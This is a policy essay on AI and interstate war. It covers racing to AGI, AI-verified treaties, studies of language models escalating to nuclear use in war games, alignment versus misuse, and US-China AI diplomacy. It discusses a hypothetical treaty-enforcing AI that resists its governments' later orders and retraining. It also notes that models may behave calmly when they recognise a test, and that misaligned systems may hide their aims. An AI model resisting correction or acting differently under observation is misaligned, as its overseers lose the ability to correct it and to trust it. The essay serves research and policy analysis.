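A loyal adviser might understand that both sides are heading for a bad outcome and still tell its own government not to stop. *Against racing to AGI* illustrates the problem with a table of payoffs for two states deciding whether to race to AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs a supporter of racing might expect, then lower the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1 to reflect the dangers they describe. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes.

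| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both would be better off if both held back than if both raced. But if B holds back, A gets 4 by racing instead of 3, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing instead of 0. An adviser that cared only about A's interests would therefore recommend racing whatever it expected B to do, and B's adviser would do the same. Both advisers could explain that mutual restraint was better, but that wouldn't prevent the race without a way to make restraint binding.

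The dangers might be worse than this table suggests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that human extinction could be much worse for a state than letting its rival gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the advisers convince both governments of this, so that the payoff for a mutual race falls to −5. Racing is then no longer the best response to a rival that races, because A would rather get 0 than −5. This is roughly what Shulman hopes warnings would achieve.

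But A would still like to race if it could make B give way. A might announce that it had handed its program to an AI that nobody could stop, hoping B would back down, and B might do the same at the same moment. Warnings reduce the danger but also give each side a reason to look reckless. The table is about racing, but two armies in a standoff could face similar choices if each most wants the other to retreat and would rather retreat itself than fight.

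Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that states don't have to accept these payoffs, because they can influence whether their rivals race, through cooperation and perhaps carefully designed deterrence. Advisers might be especially useful here, since they could look for a deal that changed the payoffs, such as one that gave B a share of A's gains if B held back.

### How AI could check a treaty

AI might help such a deal hold. Suppose A and B agree that neither will train a system above a certain size. A wants to check B's data centers, but B doesn't want A's officials to see its military secrets. Engineers from both countries could build an inspection program together and run it on a computer that both had examined. The program would read B's records and report only whether B was complying. B would then erase the program. B might allow the program into places where it would never admit human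 inspectors, because they would remember what they saw.

This would address the problem Japan had in 1904, when proving its strength would have meant revealing its plans, because B could prove one fact without revealing the rest. AI inspectors could also review far more records than people could, and do so continuously.

For the program to work, A would need to know that B hadn't tampered with the computer running it or supplied false records. B would need to know that the program couldn't leak its secrets or damage its systems. Both would have to agree on exactly what counted as a violation. Even then, the program could inspect only the places it was allowed to enter. If better algorithms let B train a dangerous system in a small hidden facility, even a perfect inspection of its large data centers would miss it.

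Verification also shows only what B has done so far. A commitment problem is about what B will do after it becomes stronger, and ordinary intent alignment may not help with that. If B's AI does whatever B's government wants, it will help the government keep the treaty this year and break it next year if the government changes its mind. A could confirm through thorough inspection that the AI was perfectly loyal to B and still have no reason to trust B's future leaders.

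To make a promise credible, B would need an AI that would enforce the treaty even when B's government wanted to break it. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), describes such a system. American and Chinese AIs together design a successor called Consensus-1, whose main purpose is to enforce a treaty, even against later orders or attempts to retrain it.

Such a system would have to control something that both governments needed, such as their advanced chips, because otherwise a government could ignore it. Each side would also have to be sure that the other wasn't hiding a second AI outside the treaty. The feature that made the treaty credible would also make any serious mistake in it hard to correct. The governments could add a rule that let them change the terms together, but then the system would have to distinguish a free agreement from one that B had forced on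 A.

The hopeful reply to the two-state case therefore sometimes relies on more than intent alignment. It also relies on AI that both rivals can verify and that will refuse some of their orders. People who had solved alignment would probably be better able to build such AI, since they would know how to give an AI a particular goal. But they might still be unable to prove to a hostile government that their system was trustworthy.

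Enforcement might not have to be perfect. In the earlier two-period example, A attacked because B couldn't be trusted to leave it 0.7 of the prize in the second period. Suppose B concedes everything in the first period, and an enforcement system has a chance e of making B keep its promise in the second. If enforcement fails, A gets 0.1. Peace is then worth

1 + 0.7e + 0.1(1 − e)

to A, compared with 1.3 for war. A prefers peace if e is greater than one third. In this example, even a system that would probably fail could be good enough to prevent the war, provided that A believed in it that much.

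Time could be a bigger obstacle than reliability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that progress in machine learning alone could produce an agreement between the United States and China that removed the loser's incentive to start a preventive war. AI can already help people deliberate about politics, and a better system might draft a good treaty in an afternoon. But legislatures need time to debate, and the public needs time to adjust. Racing makes this harder because it encourages secrecy, and people can't properly discuss a program their government is hiding. In a crisis that lasted a few days, A and B might have to rely on arrangements they had already made.

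### When capable and loyal systems still fight

Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, consider when AGIs would fail to avoid a costly conflict and find two possibilities. Either the systems don't regard the conflict as costly, meaning there is no outcome they would all prefer to it, or they are capable enough to fight but not to avoid fighting.

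The first possibility could arise from the governments' own preferences. If A's leaders would rather see both countries ruined than accept any deal with B, an AI that served them faithfully would have no deal to pursue. This preference is extreme, and the two-state case doesn't require it.

The second possibility is closer to the fear variant. Very capable systems might avoid many wars by revealing what they know and making credible promises. Clifton and colleagues see two barriers. The first is that introducing the technology cooperation needs may be risky early in the development of powerful AI. If state A let state B examine its military AI, for instance, B might find a way to disable it. A might decide to wait until it felt safer, and war could break out before then.

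The second barrier is computational. To trust a promise, B has to predict what A's system will do in situations that haven't happened yet. This can be very hard if the system is large and complicated, and harder still if its behavior depends on its own predictions about B. Greater intelligence would help A's system understand B's, but B's system might have become more complicated in the meantime.

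Some conflicts could occur even if the systems could disclose information and make commitments perfectly. The systems might make incompatible commitments. For example, State A's AI could bind itself to attack unless State B withdrew first, while State B's AI bound itself to attack unless State A withdrew first. Both commitments would be fully credible, so if neither state withdrew, both would attack. Systems might also want conflict for its own sake, for example because their training had made them spiteful.

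Clifton and colleagues then ask whether intent alignment would solve these problems. They focus on "unendorsed" conflict, which results from decisions that none of the humans in charge would approve of after suitable reflection. They describe three ways intent-aligned AGIs could end up in such a conflict. The examples here apply them to A and B.

State A might build its military AI in a way that kept it from disclosing information or making credible promises. This could seem like a sensible security measure at the time. If A couldn't change the design later, its AI might be unable to accept a deal that both governments wanted.

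**Changing what people want.** A's AI might accidentally help change the preferences of A's leaders for the worse, even while doing what they want. If it reported every possible threat from B for ten years because they had asked it to be thorough, they might come to hate B and reject compromises they would once have accepted.

An early attack might kill state A's leaders or cut them off. Their AI would then have to guess what they would have wanted. If it wrongly thought they would have wanted full retaliation, nobody could correct it.

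Clifton and colleagues exclude problems that come purely from human motives, such as leaders who order a clearly unjustified attack, so the conquest variant is mostly outside their subject. The fear variant is harder to place, because it isn't clear whether a president who attacked out of fear would still approve of his decision after reflection. Clifton and colleagues acknowledge that "endorsed after an appropriate process of reflection" is a vague standard.

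Technical work could help with the conflicts they do include. Developers could create ways for AI systems to audit each other. They could correct for human biases when teaching an AI what its operators want. One is the "fixed-pie error", the assumption that anything a rival gains must be one's own loss. An AI that learned this from A's officials would overlook deals that benefit both sides. Developers could also avoid training environments that reward spite.

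Clifton and colleagues tentatively identify the two most promising research directions as how AIs should bargain, so that intent-aligned systems don't lock in catastrophic decisions, and where a desire for conflict comes from. They think the second might be useful even if alignment failed, because developers could perhaps make a misaligned system less spiteful early in training, before it learned to hide its aims.

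There is a reasonable case against giving this work high priority. In the discussion of Critch's post, Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, argued that people with aligned AI could ask it to design cooperative AI for them. The first systems would also have an incentive to make themselves more cooperative if they thought their rivals might do the same. Shulman made a similar argument and thought the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the humans developing AI. More cooperative AIs might also be better at working together against people, a danger that Clifton and colleagues mention but don't analyze.

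Kosoy's argument depends on having enough time. If A and B had aligned systems for several years before a serious crisis, those systems could probably do much of the research on bargaining. If the crisis came first, or if A had already installed a military AI that it couldn't easily change, it would have been better to do some of that research in advance. Clifton and colleagues expect disagreements about their research to be about how likely these situations are, since few people would deny that technical work could make some difference.

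### War games with language models

Researchers have started to test how language models behave in simulated crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues (2024) had eight copies of a model each run an imaginary country. Over 14 turns, the copies chose from 27 kinds of action, from diplomatic visits to nuclear attacks. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Some games began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others with no crisis.

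All five models sometimes escalated, in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up their weapons and, in rare cases, used nuclear ones. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most violent. *Against racing to AGI* cites the study as evidence of worrying tendencies in the language models of the time, but notes that developers might be able to train AI to make military decisions more reliably than people do.

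That experiment had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave 214 national security experts a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had language models simulate teams facing the same choices. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. When the models simulated discussions among team members, the imaginary players were unrealistically polite. Describing those players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results.

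These studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models are several generations old. Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed state against another model or a copy of itself, in 21 games altogether. On each turn, a model announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

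At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95 percent of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or gave in to its opponent, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats more often led the other side to escalate than to back down. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games with no fixed end, but became much more willing to escalate when it faced a deadline.

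Payne also found that conflicts escalated faster when both sides were credible, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on credibility to keep the peace. A state can be credible because it always carries out its threats or because it always keeps its promises, but only credibility about promises makes it easier to trust a treaty.

These games don't show that aligned advisers would lead governments into nuclear war, because the models were playing leaders, whereas the hopeful argument is about AI that advises leaders. A model asked to play a ruler in a nuclear crisis may act ruthlessly because it is doing what it was asked to do. Nobody dies if it launches a missile in the game, and it may have learned from novels and strategy games that a crisis simulation is supposed to escalate. The same model might give a real president much more cautious advice.

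The games are also poor evidence that such advisers would be safe. A model that behaved calmly could have recognized that it was being tested, and Payne's results with deadlines suggest that calm behavior in one setting may not carry over to another. The games do show that developers can't assume a model that is helpful and polite in ordinary conversation will be restrained in a simulated crisis.

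An experiment closer to the two-state case would put people in charge of both countries and give each side its own AI adviser. Researchers could vary how honestly the advisers described the risk of ruin and see how often the players still attacked. They could also let the advisers verify each other's claims in some games and not in others. These two changes would test the two parts of the hopeful argument separately, although players who risk nothing might be more reckless than real leaders. The researchers would first have to check that each adviser was serving its player. The finding about pacifists and sociopaths suggests that the models of 2024 might have failed this check, since an AI that predicts the same choices for both doesn't understand what either wants.

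## What the classification changes in research and policy

A funder choosing between research on misaligned AI and work on preventing wars over AI can value each project by multiplying the probability of the harm by the share of it that the project removes. In the earlier invented example, takeover had a 6 percent chance and an existential war that depends on AI had a 1.5 percent chance. A research project that cut the risk of takeover by a hundredth would remove 0.06 percentage points. A diplomatic project that cost the same and cut the risk of war by a twentieth would remove 0.075 points, so it would be slightly better even though such a war is only a quarter as likely as takeover.

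With these figures, the diplomatic project is the better choice if it removes more than 4 percent of the risk of war. The calculation is the same whether the war is classified as misalignment, misuse, structural risk or not an AI catastrophe at all. Two funders who agree on the figures should therefore choose the same project, even if one calls the war a nuclear risk.

Nobody has good estimates of the shares. It is hard to know what fraction of takeover risk another alignment paper removes, and probably harder to know what a round of talks between governments achieves. Funders might instead divide money by the size of each category, which would give alignment 80 percent in the example because takeover makes up 80 percent of the 7.5 points. That split is right only if extra money loses its effect at about the same rate in both fields. If a thousand people already work on alignment and ten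 work on wars over AI, the next person might well do more good in the smaller group.

### Responsibility and expertise

How people classify a catastrophic war between states with aligned AI influences who feels obliged to prevent it. People who call it misalignment will expect AI developers to prevent it. People who call it misuse will look to the government that might attack and to whoever supplies its AI. People who call it structural will look to governments that could change the situation together. This kind of responsibility matters only in advance, because no court would be left to assign blame after a war that destroyed humanity's future.

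Labels also influence which experts get involved. Misalignment is a subject for machine learning researchers, misuse for specialists in security and export controls, and structural risk for diplomats and nuclear strategists. Preventing the two-state war would take all of them. To build the kind of treaty inspection program described earlier, engineers would have to know what a rival could tamper with, and diplomats would have to know what the rival might accept. This work may not get done if each group thinks the war is another group's responsibility, as Google DeepMind's researchers did when they left structural risks out of their paper.

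### What laws and company rules cover

California's SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". As California enacted the law in 2025, this means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model also has to do one of three things:

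- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A misaligned system that escapes its operators fits the third description in the law's definition, but A's and B's systems never escape. They could fit the first if they helped to design a pathogen, or the second if they chose targets without supervision. In the fear variant, B might attack merely because A's model exists, even if the model had done none of the three things. The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a lawful American war would fall outside it even if an American model designed the weapons.

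The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bases its military exemption on a system's purpose. It doesn't apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private company. A system sold for both civilian and military purposes is still covered. But a war-planning system that a defense ministry built for itself would be exempt, and classifying a resulting war as misalignment wouldn't change that. According to the Act's recitals, international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force. Leaving military AI to international law is reasonable if governments agree on rules for it, but otherwise there is little to regulate it beyond the general laws of war.

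AI companies' safety frameworks mostly concern what their models can do. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Google DeepMind's framework from the same year covered similar capabilities, along with harmful manipulation and misalignment. Tests under these frameworks could reveal that a model could design a pathogen for state A's army. They aren't designed to predict how state B's government would react to the model, which would be hard for a company to test.

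Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think safety evaluations should routinely cover misuse by a model's own designers and by adversaries who steal it, as well as by ordinary users. This change would bring company tests closer to the conquest variant. They also want companies to document how they balance their own interests against those of users and outsiders.

### When alignment makes misuse easier

The calculation at the start of this section assumed that each project affects only one danger. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give a reason to doubt this. A misaligned AGI might take control from humanity, because power helps with almost any goal. But an AGI that does what its operators want would give them the same ability to take control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human deserves that much trust.

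Large-scale misuse seems to require alignment, since a dictator can't carry out a plan with many steps using AI that doesn't reliably follow it. If alignment methods make AI more predictable and useful, they may therefore reduce the risk of AI takeover while increasing the risk of conquest.

Several existing methods seem to work this way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer. Companies use this to make models helpful and to make them refuse dangerous requests, but a small amount of further training can undo the refusals. In "constitutional AI", a language model provides much of the feedback instead of people. The researchers who introduced it acknowledged that the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". Representation engineering, which changes a model's internal activity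 directly, can make a model more or less honest.

The damage someone can do with these methods depends on their access to the model. An ordinary user can try to trick it with unusual prompts. A customer with permission to retrain it can do more. Someone who has the model itself, such as a government that built its own AI or took one from a company, can use every method.

It also matters whether an AI's goals change with its operator's. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call alignment static if the AI's goals match the operator's now, and dynamic if they would still match after the operator's goals changed. Suppose A's government is peaceful when it builds its AI, but an aggressive president takes office ten years later. A dynamically aligned system would help him plan an invasion. A statically aligned one might not, but it could also resist a later government that wanted to end a war. Hellrigel-Holderbaum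 and Dung therefore expect dynamic alignment to carry more risk of misuse and static alignment more risk of misalignment. They don't settle which kind current methods produce.

One reply is to align AI with everyone, so that it gives weight to the interests of every being that matters morally and no one is left out for it to harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this defeats the claim that alignment *by definition* makes misuse likely. But countries and companies have an incentive to build AI that favors them, and someone with access to the model could retrain it to serve a narrower group.

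Another reply is that a superhuman AI with the goal of resisting misuse would probably succeed, but people may not want to give it this goal. Customers like assistants that do what they ask, and many safety researchers want AI that humans can correct, although such AI is also easier to redirect toward something terrible.

I think neither reply is as good as the simplest one, which is that alignment can be worth the cost.

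Suppose an alignment method cuts the risk of takeover from 6 to 3 percent but raises the risk of war from 1.5 to 2 percent. The total risk falls from 7.5 to 5 percent, and the method would have to triple the risk of war to cancel its benefit. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that alignment methods may be worth using even if they inevitably make misuse more likely. Companies would also develop much of this control over AI anyway, because customers pay for AI that does what they ask. The trade-off is therefore more useful for choosing which alignment research to do than as a reason to stop.

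The paper recommends research that lowers the risk of takeover without giving operators such precise control. One candidate is robustness, which keeps a model's behavior stable when people try to trick it. Another is AI control, which uses monitoring and restrictions to limit the damage a misaligned system could do. These methods might stop a terrorist from redirecting A's AI, but they would do little to stop A's own government, which sets the system's goals and decides who monitors it.

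Rules and institutions look more promising against a government. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect many of them to reduce the risks of both takeover and misuse, for instance by easing competition or requiring outside experts to assess AI before its release. Publishing a powerful model is a harder case because it lets independent researchers study the model and keeps power from concentrating in a few hands, but also gives more people the chance to misuse it.

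### Comparing the remedies

The main remedies differ in which dangers they address, and some could make another danger worse.

| Remedy | AI takeover | Conquest variant | Fear variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Addresses it directly | Could make conquest easier, though honest advice might put A off | Better warnings, but no reason to trust the rival |
| Cooperative AI research | Little direct help, and misaligned systems might cooperate against people | Little help if A doesn't want a deal | Could help the two sides find a deal and keep it |
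| Arms control | More time for safety research | Could keep A from getting far enough ahead | Less to fear, if each side can check the other |
| Deterrence | Could delay dangerous systems | Makes an attack more costly | Could restrain both sides or start the war |

Arms control is the only measure that clearly helps in every column, but it depends on an agreement that rivals may never reach. Rendall and colleagues review proposals for a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI, an international agency to regulate it, and an international monopoly on building it. The monopoly resembles American plans from 1946 to put atomic energy under international control and faces some of the same obstacles. Even a moratorium that states could verify might not last, because better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware.

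A more modest option is to share safety research. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorization. Rendall and colleagues argue that states have a similar reason to share solutions to alignment, since nobody benefits if a rival loses control of superintelligence.

The comparison isn't perfect, because a permissive action link prevents unauthorized use without making the weapon more effective, while an alignment method might make B's military AI more reliable. A would then face a more capable enemy. A could share tests for dangerous behavior more comfortably than methods for controlling a system precisely. If A thought takeover was much more likely than war, it might reasonably share both.

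### The case for racing and the case against

Many people in American politics and the AI industry instead want their country to try to build AGI first. *Against racing to AGI* reconstructs their reasoning from four assumptions: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it while rivals don't will have a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that other countries are already racing or will be.

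Supporters add that aligned AGI could cure diseases and make everyone richer, so delay would postpone these benefits. They also argue that researchers need advanced systems to learn how to align them, so slowing down would improve safety less than it seems.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made perhaps the best-known version of the case in 2024. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to slow down at the most dangerous stage and work on safety. The United States could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. If he is right, racing reduces the risk of both AI takeover and Chinese domination.

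Rendall and colleagues find several gaps in this plan. It seems to depend on China not starting a preventive war while the United States pulls ahead. The United States would then have to intimidate or disarm a nuclear power without unacceptable losses, and to want a safety regime once it had won. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also help an American dictator.

*Against racing to AGI* questions the value of a lead. AI might improve in small steps, none of them decisive. A country with systems at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have little power over one at level 29. Rivals could stay close by stealing models or by training their own on a leading model's answers.

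Racing could also undermine safety research. Tests that reveal a dangerous system are useful only if someone can stop its development, which is harder in a race. If progress is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems before the next one arrives. They need time with advanced systems as well as access to them, which answers the claim that safety depends on advanced AI.

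Because of these doubts about the value of winning, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone in the earlier table from 4 to 3, the same as each side gets if both hold back. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in the strict sense. If B holds back, A gets 3 either way, and if B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. So as long as A's choice has no effect on B's, racing never leaves A worse off and sometimes leaves it better off.

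The argument against racing depends on how A's choice affects B's. Suppose B has a 20 percent chance of racing if A holds back and a 60 percent chance if A races. Holding back is then worth 2.4 to A on average, and racing is worth 1.8. If B's chance of racing were 20 percent whatever A did, racing would be worth 2.6, which is more than holding back. The exact figures don't matter much, but the example suggests that much of the disagreement is about whether one country would hold back if the other did.

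Some evidence suggests that it might. In 2025, *Against racing to AGI* argued that no real race was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were publishing many leading models. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues still didn't think China was clearly racing to superintelligence, but they warned that it might start if American officials kept describing a race. These observations are weaker evidence than they would be for a visible arms build-up, because a government that had decided to race would have good reason to hide it.

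### Mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Each major power would threaten to derail any rival's attempt to build superintelligence. It would begin with covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centers only as a last resort. States that expected their projects to fail would have little reason to start them.

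Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also worry about racing. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, they warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seemed worse. They think sabotage would be cheaper than a race and less likely to fail.

*Against racing to AGI* takes sabotage seriously but predicts that it would only delay superintelligence. Saboteurs can damage a large data center but can't easily stop researchers from finding better algorithms, so sabotage would be as hard to sustain as a moratorium. A delay could still be valuable if people used the time to improve alignment or negotiate a treaty.

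The greater worry is escalation. AI companies and governments will probably get better at protecting their projects, perhaps with AI that finds and fixes security flaws. If cyberattacks stopped working, missiles might be the only threat left. One state could then wrongly conclude that a rival was training a forbidden system in a secret facility, and bomb the facility. Deterrence also works only if both governments believe that the other would really attack, which probably requires both to believe that superintelligence is extremely dangerous or decisive. If the rival's leaders think superintelligence is science fiction, they may ignore warnings until they are attacked.

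Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that racing also increases the risk of nuclear escalation, and they can't say which policy is worse. They are similarly unsure how deterrence would affect alignment. It would give researchers more time, but states might train their AI to police and outmaneuver rivals, which could make it more likely to seek power.

How people count AI catastrophes could affect their view of the mutual sabotage proposal. Suppose mutual sabotage cut the risk of takeover from 6 to 5 percent but doubled the risk of AI-dependent war from 1.5 to 3 percent. An analyst who counted only takeovers would see an improvement of one percentage point, even though the total risk, including war, had risen from 7.5 to 8 percent. The analyst could avoid this mistake by considering the policy's effect on every existential risk, whether or not it is classified as an AI risk.

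### The dialogue between the United States and China

The United States and China, the two countries most likely to be in the positions of A and B, have begun to discuss AI but have agreed on little that would bind them. In September 2026, President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the new dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The governments would alert each other directly to serious incidents, and he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

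Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. On the same day, Trump opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

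Bessent reported the most specific result the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports this alongside the account of China's state news agency, in which Xi said only that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. The military commitment therefore seems to rest on the American account. It would go further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which concerned only nuclear weapons.

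If both countries kept to it, this commitment would make a war like Martin's "60 Second War" less likely, because someone could still stop the fighting. It would do less to prevent the conquest variant, in which a human orders the attack. The alert channel might help in the fear variant if one side could quickly explain an accident that looked like an attack. None of these measures limits what either country may build, so they don't remove the fear that a rival will soon be much stronger.

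Meanwhile, competition over chips has intensified. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). American officials can see such restrictions as a way to stay safely ahead, while Chinese officials may see them as an attempt to gain a permanent lead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the presidents are expected to meet again in Miami in December.
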